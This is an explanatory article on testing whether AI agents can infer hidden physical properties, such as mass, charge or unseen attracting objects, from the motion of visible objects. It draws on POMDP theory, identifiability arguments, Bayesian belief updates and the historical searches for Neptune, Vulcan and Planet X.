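# Inferring hidden physical properties from the motion of other objects as a test of world models in AI agents

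## What the task is and what it is meant to test

To infer a hidden physical cause, an agent (a person or program) uses the motion of visible objects to work out a fact that no view of the scene shows. The fact may be a number, such as the mass or electric charge of a visible object, or the existence and position of an unseen object. Psychologists give such tasks to people, and machine-learning researchers give them to neural networks, robots and language models.

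In one example, five balls drift across a smooth table, seen from above. Four appear to move in straight lines, but the fifth curves towards an apparently empty part of the table and leaves in a new direction. An invisible object has either pulled it or pushed it from the other side. An agent watching this may have to locate the object, predict the path of the next ball to pass, or roll its own ball across the table without losing it to the pull. The object that exerts the force is called the *source*, and a visible ball whose curved path is used to measure that force is called a *test particle*.

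### Three versions of the task

How hard this is depends a great deal on what somebody has told the agent beforehand.

In the first version, *hidden property*, every object is visible, but the agent lacks one fact about it, such as its mass, charge or friction, that no single view reveals. *ComPhy* (2022) tests this with questions about simulated videos, and each test video shows three to five objects. An object is heavy or light, and its charge is positive, negative or zero. Its colour, shape and material reveal neither its mass nor its charge, so the agent must infer them from events. For example, two objects that repel each other without touching must carry the same charge. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test in which a simulated robot's finger pushes an object around an arena. The object's mass, drag and contact stiffness (how hard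 it pushes back when touched) change from one episode to the next while its appearance stays the same.

Keeping the property hidden takes care. Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI*, sort an object's variables by how much an observer must see to infer them. A single frame reveals size and position, a stretch of video reveals velocity, and only interactions with other objects reveal mass or charge. Of the 16 benchmarks they survey, only two contain variables that must be inferred from interactions. Others vary mass but make heavier objects bigger, so a single frame is enough. In one data set for *Visual Interaction Networks*, Watters, Tacchetti and colleagues (2017) varied the mass of simulated balls but held density constant, so a ball's radius determined its mass.

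Another data set from Watters and colleagues belongs to the second version, the *announced hidden object*, in which a whole object is missing from view and the agent is given that information. They simulated sets of three or six balls with a spring between every pair, and left one randomly chosen ball out of the picture. Their network had to output a position and velocity for every ball, including the missing one. Nobody told it in words that a ball was missing, but its output had one more slot than there were visible balls, which gave it the same information, and training corrected it against the true positions. *Structural Inference under Hidden Agents* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets up much the same problem with up to five hidden objects. The system trains on complete trajectories, then has to work from the visible objects alone, and its output has a fixed number of slots for the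 missing ones.

In the third version, the *unannounced hidden object*, the agent isn't told that anything is missing and has to think of the possibility itself. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) puts language models into simulated worlds and asks them to find the laws of motion by experiment. One world, named after dark matter, contains 35 particles: 20 visible ones, 10 hidden sources, and 5 test particles whose starting positions and velocities the model chooses. The model receives data on the 25 that aren't hidden. It is warned that the physics may differ from our own, but it isn't told about hidden particles.

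The third version adds more difficulty than it seems to, because the agent no longer knows that there is an unseen ball. In the second version, it has to search over places where the ball might be. In the third, it can also explain a bent path using only what it already sees: the force law may have an odd shape, the visible balls may differ in mass, or the measurements may be bad. It has to reject these explanations before an extra object becomes worth considering. An agent may therefore fail the third version because it never looked for a hidden source, even if it is good at locating one.

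A test can also withhold the hint that hidden properties exist. *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (Ried, Eva and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple learning program that was given 27 objects, each labelled only with a number, and had to predict how each would behave in six experiments. The outcomes depended on mass, charge and size, each of which governed two experiments, but the program was not shown these variables or given any hint that they existed. A program could predict all 162 outcomes perfectly by memorising them, without representing mass at all. But if it has learned that the results of hanging an object from a spring and striking it depend on the same underlying quantity, it can do the first experiment on a new object and predict the second, whereas a program that has only memorised outcomes must do both.

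### Why an object behind a screen is a different test

A more familiar test also involves things out of sight. An object rolls behind a screen, or a hand closes over a coin, and the observer is tested on whether they still expect it to be there. Psychologists call this expectation *object permanence*, and infants show it at about five months. It is now a standard and difficult test for video models too. *MemoBench* (2026) tested ten video-generating models on 360 videos in which things disappear and come back, and none kept track of them reliably. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, compared 14 such models on a 300-question exam and released 1.5 million training examples meant to teach the skill.

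In the coin example, unlike the drifting balls, the observer has already seen the hidden object, so memory is enough, plus a little extrapolation if the object was moving. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) covered up a ball and examined what V-JEPA 2, a network that predicts the masked parts of a video from the visible parts, filled in for the covered region. When the ball was stationary, the three sizes of the network kept it in between 13% and 41% of scenes on average. A baseline that used no physics and only copied the last visible view kept it in 97–98%. Copying can't work for a source that has never been in view, because there is no last view to copy.

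Xie and Alanwar also ran a control in which the ball never appeared, so the correct answer was that no ball was present, and a model that reported one was showing a bias. In the hidden-object versions of the task, however, the agent has to report an object that never appeared. An agent that believed in all the objects it had seen, and no others, would do perfectly on object permanence but fail to find the source.

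The two tests also differ in when the evidence arrives. Once the hand has closed over the coin, the observer gets no new evidence and must remember the coin. A hidden source keeps pulling, so every ball that passes provides new evidence about it. A poor score on screened objects therefore does not predict a poor score on hidden sources, or vice versa. Gong and colleagues make the same distinction for data in general, between an object that is absent from the whole record and one whose record has gaps.

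### Partial observability, belief states and world models

All of these tests involve *partial observability*, meaning that an agent's observations do not determine the full state of the world. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, attributes this to two causes. Different states may give the same reading, and sensor noise may make one state give different readings at different times. The table has the first problem by design, because moving the invisible source a few inches to the left would not change a photograph taken at that instant. Wiemann and colleagues add the second by putting random error into the positions they report.

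The standard mathematical model of acting under these conditions is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a POMDP by six parts, which fit the table as follows.

- *S* is the set of states. One state *s* lists the position and velocity of every ball, source included, with their masses and charges.
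- *A* is the set of actions, such as launching a test particle or pushing a ball. An agent that only watches a video has a single action, which is to wait.
- *T* is the transition function. *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. On the table, *T* is the laws of motion.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, here pictures of the visible balls.
- *O* is the observation function. *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) is the probability of observing *o* when action *a* has led to state *s*′.
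- *R* is the reward function. *R*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate payoff the agent can expect, for instance for naming the right spot.

The agent tries to maximise its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. To hide a ball, the researcher changes the observation function *O* so that the ball no longer appears in the pictures, but leaves the transition function *T* alone so that it still pulls on the other balls. When the hidden property is a constant, such as the mass of an object the robot is touching, a narrower model called the hidden-parameter Markov decision process fits. *IMPULSE* (2026), a paper on robots that push an object before predicting its motion, describes this model as a way to formalise dynamics that differ by a few latent parameters.

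An agent that reacts only to its latest observation does badly in a POMDP. Spaan gives an example with two states that look identical and two actions. In each state, one action moves the agent to the other state and earns a reward of 1, while the other leaves it in place and earns −1. The rewarded action differs between the two states, so the agent should alternate. If each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, an agent that could see the state would collect 10 in total. An agent that has no memory and cannot see the state collects at best −8 if it always picks the same action, and averages 0 if it picks by coin toss. An agent that remembers its own last action gets at least 8. The need for memory is simpler on the table, because a single frame cannot show that a path bends.

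Storing every past frame would be enough, but a *belief state* is a more compact form of memory. It is the probability distribution over possible states of the world, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a single best guess cannot replace it, because an unsure agent may do better to gather information first, and a best guess does not record how unsure the agent is. The agent can revise its belief state after each observation using Bayes' rule.

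That revision needs *T* and *O*. Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the agent starts with a complete and correct model of the world. This assumption is at least coherent for the first two versions of the task, because the agent can list the masses an object might have, or the places an unseen ball might be, and spread its belief over the list. The assumption fails in the unannounced version. If every state the agent considers contains five balls, any state with a sixth has zero probability, and no amount of evidence can raise it. The agent has to add possibilities to its list, and the POMDP has no step for that. Ried and colleagues point out that their own test is not a POMDP. In that test, an object's number determines the outcome of every experiment, so the agent's input is complete, but the agent lacks the concept that would organise it.

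A *world model* is an internal representation of how the world changes that can be used to predict the results of events and actions. Its predictions start from the belief state, which covers what is probably the case now. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Some researchers want a model for understanding, meaning a compact internal state that exposes the causes at work, while others want one for prediction and judge it by the futures it generates. When causes are hidden, a model can meet the second aim without meeting the first. For example, a video generator may produce convincing footage of drifting balls without representing the object that bends their paths. A world model can still leave out a lot of detail. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026),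 a representation used to decide whether a drawer will open can omit the texture of the wood but must keep the possibility that a latch is holding the drawer shut.

### Why researchers use physics

An advantage of testing agents on hidden physical properties, rather than on other hidden causes such as people's intentions, is that the experimenter knows the answer. A simulator needs a definite mass for every object and position for every source, so a grader can compare the agent's answer with the truth. The experimenter can also run the same scene twice, changing only one property. Tan and colleagues do this with pairs of episodes that begin from the same state and receive the same pushes, so any difference in the motion comes from the property they changed.

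Physics tasks can also be designed so that the answer can be inferred from a sequence of frames but not from any single frame. Drag is the clearest example. In the arena used by Tan and colleagues, a gliding object loses speed exponentially at a rate equal to its drag coefficient, whatever its mass. An object with a coefficient of 0.5 per second keeps about 61% of its speed after one second, while one with a coefficient of 1 keeps about 37%. Photographs of the two objects at the moment of release are identical, so object recognition can't tell them apart.

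An agent that infers the wrong mass or source position will mispredict the next collision, and a robot will grip too hard or push too far. *PhysCaP* (2026) deals with robot tasks whose success depends on mass or stiffness. In its experiments, models that interpret images and text could not reliably infer these properties from vision alone, and their wrong estimates caused errors in the plans built on them. The system therefore has the robot handle the object to measure these properties.

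A further difficulty with language models is that they have been trained on physics textbooks, so a model that names an inverse-square law may have recalled it rather than inferred it from the data. Wiemann and colleagues address this by inventing the physics. Their 22 worlds include short-range forces that decay exponentially with distance and forces that periodically reverse direction. They acknowledge that these worlds are small, hold few particles, and have none of the instrument faults of a real laboratory, so a good score is evidence about reasoning under simplified conditions.

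### What must be inside the agent

All of these tests are meant to show what an agent must have inside it to succeed. A correct answer does not settle this, because two networks that work differently could get the same score on the original test. One could learn, from millions of examples, to turn the shape of a bent path directly into a spot on the table. It would mark the source correctly, though it may contain nothing that represents an object with a position and a pull. The other could represent such an object and use it to work out its predictions.

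Researchers have tried several ways to tell whether a network represents the hidden source or has only learned to map paths to locations. Wiemann and colleagues grade a model's predictions and its verbal explanation separately. Tan and colleagues test whether the hidden number can be recovered from the network's internal state and whether the network's forecasts change when that number does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) takes a theoretical approach, arguing that a sufficiently general agent must have learned a representation of its environment. The simplest test is to ask a different question, such as where a heavier ball would go if it came in from the opposite side at half the speed. A network that represents the source can use that representation to predict the new path, while one that only maps paths to locations has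 no basis for an answer.

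## What motion can and cannot reveal about a hidden cause

A hidden quantity is *identifiable* if the available observations could in principle fix its value. If two different values would produce exactly the same observations, no reasoner can tell which is the true one. An agent can reduce noise by averaging more measurements, but averaging doesn't help when both values would produce the same readings. If a test asks for an unidentifiable quantity, the agent can only guess among the values that fit the observations, so a wrong guess among them isn't evidence of poor reasoning.

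### Masses from a collision, charges from a force

Ball A moves at 4 metres per second and strikes ball B, which is at rest. The collision is elastic, meaning that the balls' total kinetic energy stays the same. A rebounds at 2 metres per second, and B leaves at the same speed in A's original direction. A's velocity has changed by 6 metres per second (from 4 one way to 2 the other way) and B's by 2. Collisions conserve momentum, which is mass times velocity, so A's mass times 6 must equal B's mass times 2. B therefore has three times A's mass.

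When two balls collide, their motion reveals only the ratio of their masses. Balls of 1 and 3 kilograms would move at the same velocities as balls of 10 and 30 kilograms. Watching them collide again would not determine their individual masses, but watching one of them collide with a third ball of known mass would.

The answer also depends on what the observer already knows about the physics. Suppose B is invisible, and the observer sees A arrive at 4 metres per second and bounce back at 2. An observer who knows that the collision is elastic can still work out that B is three times as heavy as A. Without that knowledge, B might instead be five times as heavy, with the balls separating at 80% of the speed at which they met, since A would rebound in exactly the same way. B's speed after the collision would distinguish these cases (2 metres per second if B is three times as heavy, 1.2 if it is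 five times as heavy), but the observer can't see B.

The force between two charged objects is proportional to the product of their charges, so changing the sign of every charge in a scene leaves every force and path the same. An observer can therefore learn that two objects carry opposite charges, but not which one is positive, unless they know the sign of at least one charge in the scene. The motion also doesn't fix the size of the charges if the masses are unknown. Each object's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass, so doubling every charge and quadrupling every mass makes the forces four times as large but leaves the accelerations unchanged. For a particle moving through a known external field, the path depends on charge divided by mass, so an observer can learn only that ratio from it.

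### Locating a hidden attractor

Suppose a hidden source is fixed somewhere on a line. It pulls test particles with an acceleration of *S*/*d*², where *S* is its strength and *d* is its distance from the particle. As with gravity, the particle's own mass makes no difference. An observer releases a test particle at position 0 and sees it accelerate at 1 unit towards +*x*. Any pair with *S* = *d*² would explain this, including a source of strength 1 at distance 1, strength 4 at distance 2 or strength 9 at distance 3.

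A second particle at −1 distinguishes these candidates, because an extra unit of distance changes the source's effect more when the source is close than when it is far.

| Candidate source | Acceleration at 0 | Acceleration at −1 | Acceleration at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 1 at *x* = 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Strength 4 at *x* = 2 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Strength 9 at *x* = 3 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
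| Strength 0.8 at *x* = 0.8, pull falling as 1/*d* | 1 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

The observer could get the extra reading by continuing to watch the original particle, since the ambiguity exists only for a single reading at a single place. After drifting half a unit to the right, the particle would accelerate at 4, 1.78 or 1.44 under the three inverse-square candidates.

The differences are small for distant sources. Sources at distances 10 and 11, each strong enough to produce an acceleration of 1 at position 0, would produce accelerations of 0.826 and 0.840 at −1. Identifying the distance therefore requires measuring acceleration to better than 2%. The next section works out how an ideal reasoner would divide its belief among such candidates.

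The last row of the table shows that the inferred position depends on the assumed force law. If the pull falls off as 1/*d* instead of 1/*d*², a weaker and closer source matches the first two readings exactly. An observer who wrongly assumed an inverse-square law would put the source at 2 instead of 0.8, and would need a third reading, at −2, to detect the mistake.

On a table, which has two dimensions, the observer can also use direction. A test particle released from rest starts to move straight towards an attracting source, so its first movement gives a line on which the source must lie. A second particle, released anywhere off that line, gives another, and the source is where the lines cross. For example, if a particle at the origin sets off along the *x*-axis and one at (0, 1) moves two units across for every unit down, the source is at (2, 0). The method works even if the observer doesn't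 know how the pull weakens with distance, provided the pull acts along the line joining the particle and the source. The observer can also tell a pull from a push, since the lines cross ahead of the particles if the source attracts and behind them if it repels. The method assumes a single source. With two, the lines from three or more particles will generally fail to meet at one point, which is a sign that the observer's account is incomplete.

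### Neptune

Astronomers faced a harder version of the attractor problem in the 1840s. Uranus kept straying from its computed path even after they had allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. Krajnović (2016), in *The contrivance of Neptune*, lists the proposed explanations: errors in the old observations, a comet impact, a medium slowing the planet, a massive moon, a different law of gravity far from the Sun, or another planet. Errors in the old observations could not explain why the new ones also departed from the computed path, and a single comet impact could not explain a drift that kept changing. Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, shows from the papers of the Paris astronomer Urbain Le Verrier that he treated a change in the law of gravity as a last resort. Le Verrier looked for an unseen planet instead.

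The planet's pull on Uranus depended mainly on its mass divided by the square of its distance, which is the *S*/*d*² of the attractor example. To get past the ambiguity, both Le Verrier and John Couch Adams, who was working separately in Cambridge, took a starting distance from the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the planets, which gave about 38 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). Le Verrier wrote to Johann Galle in Berlin to tell him where to look. Galle received the letter on 23 September 1846 and found Neptune that night, within a degree of the predicted place.

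The predicted orbit was much less accurate. Le Verrier gave a mean distance of 36.15 astronomical units and, Laskar notes, said it had to lie between 35.04 and 37.90, but the true figure is about 30.1. His planet had 36 times the mass of the Earth, according to Batygin, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The Planet Nine Hypothesis*, while Neptune has 17. They add that the prediction was far more accurate for mass divided by distance squared than for either quantity alone. By their own figures, this is true for mass but not for distance. Le Verrier's ratio was about 1.5 times the true value, his mass 2.1 times and his distance 1.2 times.

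Le Verrier could get the position right and the orbit wrong because they affected the motion of Uranus differently. Uranus moves faster than Neptune and overtook it in 1822. Neptune pulled it forward along its orbit before then and back afterwards. The timing of the change showed roughly where the unseen planet was, even with the distance off by a fifth. The elongated orbit that Le Verrier calculated also brought his planet in to about 33 astronomical units around the time of the search, so its path was closest to Neptune's in the years that mattered. The Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery a "happy accident" because the real orbit differed so much from the predicted one. Krajnović thinks the predictions were sound. Peirce himself came to think that Neptune could account for the motion of Uranus, after he worked out Neptune's mass from the orbit of its moon Triton.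 Triton was a much better test particle because astronomers could see how far it was from Neptune.

Astronomers also had to infer Uranus's undisturbed orbit, because nobody had ever seen the planet move without Neptune's pull. Krajnović reports a modern analysis in which Neptune's pull alone would have displaced Uranus by almost 550 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), yet astronomers saw discrepancies of only 50 to 100 arcseconds. A slightly wrong estimate of the shape of Uranus's own orbit had hidden most of the effect. Similarly, an observer who doesn't know how fast a ball was moving when it entered the scene may attribute part of a hidden source's pull to the ball's starting velocity.

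For Neptune, Le Verrier gave a best value with narrow limits, and the limits were wrong. He had handled this kind of ambiguity more carefully two years earlier, when he concluded that four months of observations could not determine the orbit of a comet seen in 1770. He published a continuous family of possible orbits, all depending on one unknown number. Laskar quotes his remark that one orbit consistent with the observations might have sent the comet into Jupiter. Without knowing the number, Le Verrier could still show that no orbit in the family matched either of two comets, discovered in 1843 and 1844, that some astronomers had taken for the 1770 comet. An agent may likewise be able to answer the question it was asked without being able to identify the hidden quantity.

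### Vulcan and Planet X

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse whose closest point to the Sun, the *perihelion*, advances by about 5,600 arcseconds a century as seen from Earth. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) attributes 5,026 arcseconds of this to the slow wobble of Earth's axis and about 532 to the pull of the other planets, which leaves some 43 unexplained. Le Verrier found this excess in 1859 and estimated it at 38 arcseconds. Simon Newcomb raised the figure to 42.95 in 1882, according to *Empirical Foundations of the Relativistic Gravity* (Ni, 2005).

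Le Verrier reasoned as he had about Uranus and proposed an unseen planet, or a belt of smaller bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. The press named the planet Vulcan. Again the motion determined only a combination of mass and distance, this time mass multiplied by distance squared. Batygin and colleagues calculate that a planet of about three Earth masses circling the Sun every three days would have explained Mercury's motion. By the same formula, a planet twice as far from the Sun with a quarter of the mass would have had the same effect. An amateur astronomer reported seeing Vulcan in 1859, and others later reported sightings too. The search partly motivated eclipse expeditions in 1901, 1905 and 1908, according to *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014), but nobody found credible evidence of the planet.

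Others tried changing the law of gravity. Asaph Hall showed that if the force fell off with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, Mercury's perihelion would advance by the right amount. But Berche and Medina point out that the same exponent spoiled the agreement for the other planets. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity gave about 43 arcseconds a century without a hidden mass or an adjustable exponent.

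Vulcan, Hall's exponent and general relativity all explained the anomaly in Mercury's perihelion equally well. The anomaly was a single number, and a planet with an adjustable mass and distance can match any single number. Other observations separated the three explanations. The orbits of the other planets counted against Hall's exponent, the failed searches counted against Vulcan, and the bending of starlight near the Sun, observed in 1919, counted in favour of general relativity. These observations played the same role as the third test particle in the last row of the table above. Le Verrier preferred a hidden object to a new law for both Uranus and Mercury. He was right about Uranus and wrong about Mercury, but neither anomaly alone could show which explanation was correct.

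The hunt for Planet X shows that an unexplained motion can have a cause other than an unseen planet or a flawed law of gravity. After the discovery of Neptune, small discrepancies seemed to remain in the orbit of Uranus, and Percival Lowell inferred another planet of about seven Earth masses. In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto close to the predicted position, but Pluto turned out to have only about 0.002 Earth masses, roughly 3,200 times less than Lowell had inferred. Batygin and colleagues explain that the discrepancies came from a small error in the mass of Neptune, and disappeared when astronomers corrected it by 0.5% after Voyager 2 flew past the planet. A grader who checked only the location of Planet X would have marked Lowell correct, because Pluto was in roughly the right place.

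### Motions that leave no trace of the property

Even with the right law and precise measurements, an observer can't infer a quantity if the objects never do anything that depends on it. Engineers say that such motion does not *excite* the quantity. In the arena that Tan and colleagues built, for example, an hour of free gliding would determine an object's drag precisely but contain no information about its mass. A collision is so quick that drag hardly acts, but the change in velocity depends directly on mass. A short clip with one good impact can therefore reveal more about mass than a long clip without one.

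In 2026 a group of researchers turned this idea into theorems about video. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics from Video*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), considered objects that obey the equation

*z*″ + γ₁*z*′ + γ₀*z* = 0

Here *z* is position, *z*′ velocity and *z*″ acceleration. The coefficient γ₁ measures damping, and γ₀ measures the strength of the pull back towards the centre. A pendulum making small swings satisfies this equation, with γ₀ equal to the strength of gravity divided by the length of the string. A neural network turns each video frame into a single number, and training adjusts the network and both coefficients together until the numbers fit the equation. Because the network isn't given the true positions, it might learn a distorted scale, stretched at one end for instance, on which the numbers satisfy an equation of the same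 form with the wrong coefficients.

The theorem gives a condition that rules this out: within some range of positions, the object must pass through every position at three different velocities. The reason is a piece of school algebra. Call the network's number *f*(*z*) and its fitted coefficients η₁ and η₀. If the true positions and the network's numbers both obey equations of the required form, then an object passing through *z* at velocity *v* must satisfy

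*f*″(*z*)*v*² + (η₁ − γ₁)*f*′(*z*)*v* + [η₀*f*(*z*) − γ₀*z* *f*′(*z*)] = 0

At any one position, this equation is quadratic in *v*, so it has at most two solutions unless all its coefficients are zero. If it holds at three different velocities, every coefficient must therefore be zero. A zero first coefficient means that the network's scale is evenly spaced, whatever its units and starting point, and zeros for the other two mean that the fitted γ₁ and γ₀ are the true values.

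The amount of video needed depends on the damping. A lightly damped pendulum loses speed with each swing, so it crosses the middle many times at different velocities, and a single clip of two full swings is always enough. A heavily damped one returns to rest and passes any position at most twice, so the theorem requires three clips with different starts. Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated pendulums. In one set, where both true coefficients were 4, three clips that met the condition gave estimates of 4.02 and 4.04, while three that did not gave 2.35 and 2.76. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary in practice. An undamped pendulum crosses each position at only two velocities, one in each direction, yet long clips of it gave good estimates. The paper attributes this to the program fitting separate frames rather than a continuous curve.

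On real videos of pendulums with strings of 0.45, 0.90 and 1.50 metres, the method estimated lengths of 0.50, 0.97 and 1.60 metres. An older method called PAIG estimated 1.01 metres for all three, so it had not measured the strings. Testing only the 0.90-metre string would have missed this, because 1.01 is fairly close to the true length.

The equation in that paper is an unusually easy case because its coefficients do not depend on the units of position. A follow-up, *On Parameters of Nonlinear Scalar Dynamics from Video* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), extends the theory to equations where units matter. Take a spring whose restoring force has an extra term β*z*³. If the network's scale is twice as large as the true one, the fitted β is four times too small, but the fit is just as good. The video determines the sign of β, but finding its size requires a length known from another source,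 such as the true distance between two positions in the video. If there is also a term γ*z*⁵, then γ/β² is identifiable even though γ and β separately are not. The masses in the collision example behave in the same way. Estimating gravity from free fall also requires a known length. Using the diameter of the falling ball, the researchers estimated gravity at 9.37 metres per second squared, against a true value of 9.81.

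Their clearest example of poor excitation is a cart on a spring, slowed by a drag that grows with the square of its speed. When the cart moves in only one direction, this drag has the same mathematical form as a distortion in the network's scale. Trained on one-way motion at six speeds, the network recovered positions to within about 1% but got the drag wrong by a median of 45%. When it was trained on motion in both directions at just two speeds, the position error was still about 1%, but the drag error fell to 1.3%. So an agent can track an object accurately while misjudging the forces on it, which is a reason not to take good tracking as evidence that a model has learned the physics.

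These results apply to a single moving quantity and an equation whose form the researchers chose in advance. A less accurate equation can give a worse estimate. When Wang and colleagues fitted the small-swing equation to a real pendulum with a 0.50-metre string, they estimated its length at 0.565 metres, compared with 0.515 using the full equation. Neither paper covers several objects pulling on one another, so there is no comparable guarantee yet for the balls and the hidden source.

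### Same observations, different response to an action

Two systems that look identical to an observer may respond very differently when someone acts on them. In the collision example, the pair of balls with masses of 1 and 3 kilograms moves in the same way as the pair with masses of 10 and 30, as long as nothing else acts on them. If a robot pushes ball A with the same force in each case, the heavier one accelerates a tenth as fast. The push is an *intervention*, an action that changes the physical system, and it provides a known force against which to compare the masses.

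Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Physically Viable World Models* that a model trained only to predict observations can fail when an agent acts on its predictions, because different physical systems can produce the same observations and then respond differently to the agent's actions. They attribute the problem to what the training data contain, and say more passive video may not solve it. Their simulated scenes look nearly the same but differ in their physics. In one, a ball rolls down a ramp into a tower of blocks that may be wood or steel. In another, a ball hits a cup of liquid, which tips or stays upright depending on the ball's mass and how full the cup is. In the third, a robot arm pushes a wall that slides or topples depending on the friction of the floor and the height of the push.

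The argument is sound, but it's easy to overstate. If neither the picture nor the text gives any clue to the ball's mass, even a perfect reasoner would fail to predict whether the cup tips, so a wrong answer is weak evidence about the model's grasp of physics. A better test in that case is whether the model recognises that the answer depends on the mass. Thorpe and colleagues accept that an agent may be able to identify the system if it has full access to the state, strong prior knowledge of the physics, or a rich enough set of interventions. The pendulum results show that passive video can also be enough when the motion happens to depend on the quantity being inferred. The advantage of acting is that an agent doesn't have to wait for such motion to occur.

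In one demonstration, a robot has to pour half a glass of an unknown liquid. Water and honey need different pouring times, so the robot first makes a test pour with a fixed movement. A program then simulates the same pour with many different viscosities and selects the one that best matches the test pour in how fast the second glass filled, how much liquid stayed behind, how much spilled and when the first drops arrived. The robot uses that viscosity to plan the real pour. If the estimate is still too uncertain, the robot can watch the level in the second glass and stop when it is half full, which does not require knowing the viscosity.

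## What an ideal reasoner would believe

In the attractor example, three inverse-square sources were equally plausible after the first reading, and a second reading could make one more plausible than the others only to the extent that it was accurate. An ideal reasoner would then use Bayes' rule to assign each source a probability rather than settle on one, and would update those probabilities after every reading.

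### The update and a worked example

Let *b*(*s*) be the probability that the agent currently gives to state *s*. The agent takes action *a* and observes *o*. Its new belief in any state *s*′ is

*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) × [Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*)] / *P*(*o* | *a*, *b*)

The sum Σ runs over every state *s* the world might have been in. It multiplies the old probability of each by the transition probability *T*, and the total is the probability of *s*′ before the agent looks. Multiplying by the observation probability *O* then gives more weight to states in which the agent was likely to see what it saw. The divisor *P*(*o* | *a*, *b*) is the probability of the observation averaged over everything the agent thought possible. It is the same for every *s*′ and makes the new probabilities add to 1.

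All three candidate sources would produce exactly the first reading, so the agent starts with a probability of 1/3 for each. It then releases a test particle at −1 and measures an acceleration of 0.40 with an instrument whose errors are Gaussian (bell-curve) with a standard deviation of 0.1. The source doesn't move, so the sum over *T* leaves each probability at 1/3. *O* is proportional to exp(−*z*²/2), where *z* is the difference between the measured and predicted accelerations, in standard deviations.

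| Candidate | Predicted acceleration | *z* | exp(−*z*²/2) | Times prior of 1/3 | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 1 at *x* = 1 | 0.250 | 1.50 | 0.325 | 0.108 | 0.22 |
| Strength 4 at *x* = 2 | 0.444 | −0.44 | 0.906 | 0.302 | 0.60 |
| Strength 9 at *x* = 3 | 0.563 | −1.63 | 0.267 | 0.089 | 0.18 |

The products add up to 0.499, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The middle source is now the most probable, but the other two still have a combined probability of 40% because the noise is nearly as large as the gaps between the predictions.

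These probabilities depend on the list of candidates. If the agent had also included the 1/*d* source at 0.8, with an equal prior, that source and the middle one would each have had a probability of about 0.38.

The update also does not reveal when the truth is missing from the list. If the reading had been 1.0, the agent would have given the strongest source a probability of 0.997, even though the reading is more than four standard deviations from that source's prediction, because the other two fit even worse. *EMPIRIC* (2026), which describes a planner for robots, adds a check for this. The program replays each recorded stretch of motion under a grid of parameter settings. If even the best setting leaves a typical error of more than two standard deviations, the program excludes that stretch from the fit and reports it as evidence of a missing mechanism. An agent with such a check at least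 has a reason to look for an unannounced source.

### Why the belief is enough for choosing actions

Suppose one agent reads 0.40 twice at −1, while another reads 0.35 and then 0.45. Their beliefs are identical, because with Gaussian noise both pairs of readings favour each candidate over the others by the same factor. The agents will never have a reason to act differently. Because a POMDP is Markov, the chance of any future reading or reward is an average over the possible present states, weighted by the belief. The next belief depends only on the present one, the action and the new observation, so the same argument applies at every later step. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) express this result in terms of value: the most reward an agent can expect after an action depends on its history only through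 its belief.

The simplest case is a row of gambling machines with fixed but unknown chances of paying out. *Reinforcement Learning*, by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, uses this case to introduce belief states. The agent only needs to count the pulls and payouts for each machine, and can forget their order. If it starts by treating every payout rate as equally likely, a machine that has paid *w* times in *n* pulls has a chance of (*w* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of paying next time. Finding the best action still takes a lot of computation, because the number of counts a planner has to consider grows exponentially with the number of pulls ahead.

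The argument assumes that *T* and *O* are correct and that the state includes everything that affects the future. If an agent's belief covers the source's position but not the charge of the agent's test particle, the belief may leave out information that old readings contain about the charge.

### What a single best guess loses

Suppose the agent can earn 1 point by rolling its ball through position 1, but will lose 10 points if the source is there. An agent that remembers only its best guess, that the source is at position 2, will roll the ball. One that remembers the whole distribution, including the 22% probability that the source is at position 1, expects 0.78 × 1 − 0.22 × 10, or about −1.4 points, and doesn't roll.

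The best guess alone is also a poor starting point for the next update. Suppose a third test particle, at −2, gives a reading of 0.36, exactly as the strongest source predicts. Taken alone, this reading gives that source a probability of 0.63. Combined with the earlier belief, it leaves the middle source ahead, 0.64 to 0.34. An agent that had stored only "position 2" couldn't work this out, because it wouldn't know how far ahead the middle source had been.

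Storing an average can be worse, because the average may be a value that has already been ruled out. If the source is at either 1 or 3 with equal probability, its average position is 2. *Breaking the Epistemic Trap* (2026) makes this objection to the extended Kalman filter, a standard engineering method that represents belief as a single bell curve and so merges distinct hypotheses into one estimate. *Belief Memory* (2026) finds a similar fault in the memory systems of language-model agents, which record definite conclusions from uncertain evidence.

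### Fixed properties and moving objects

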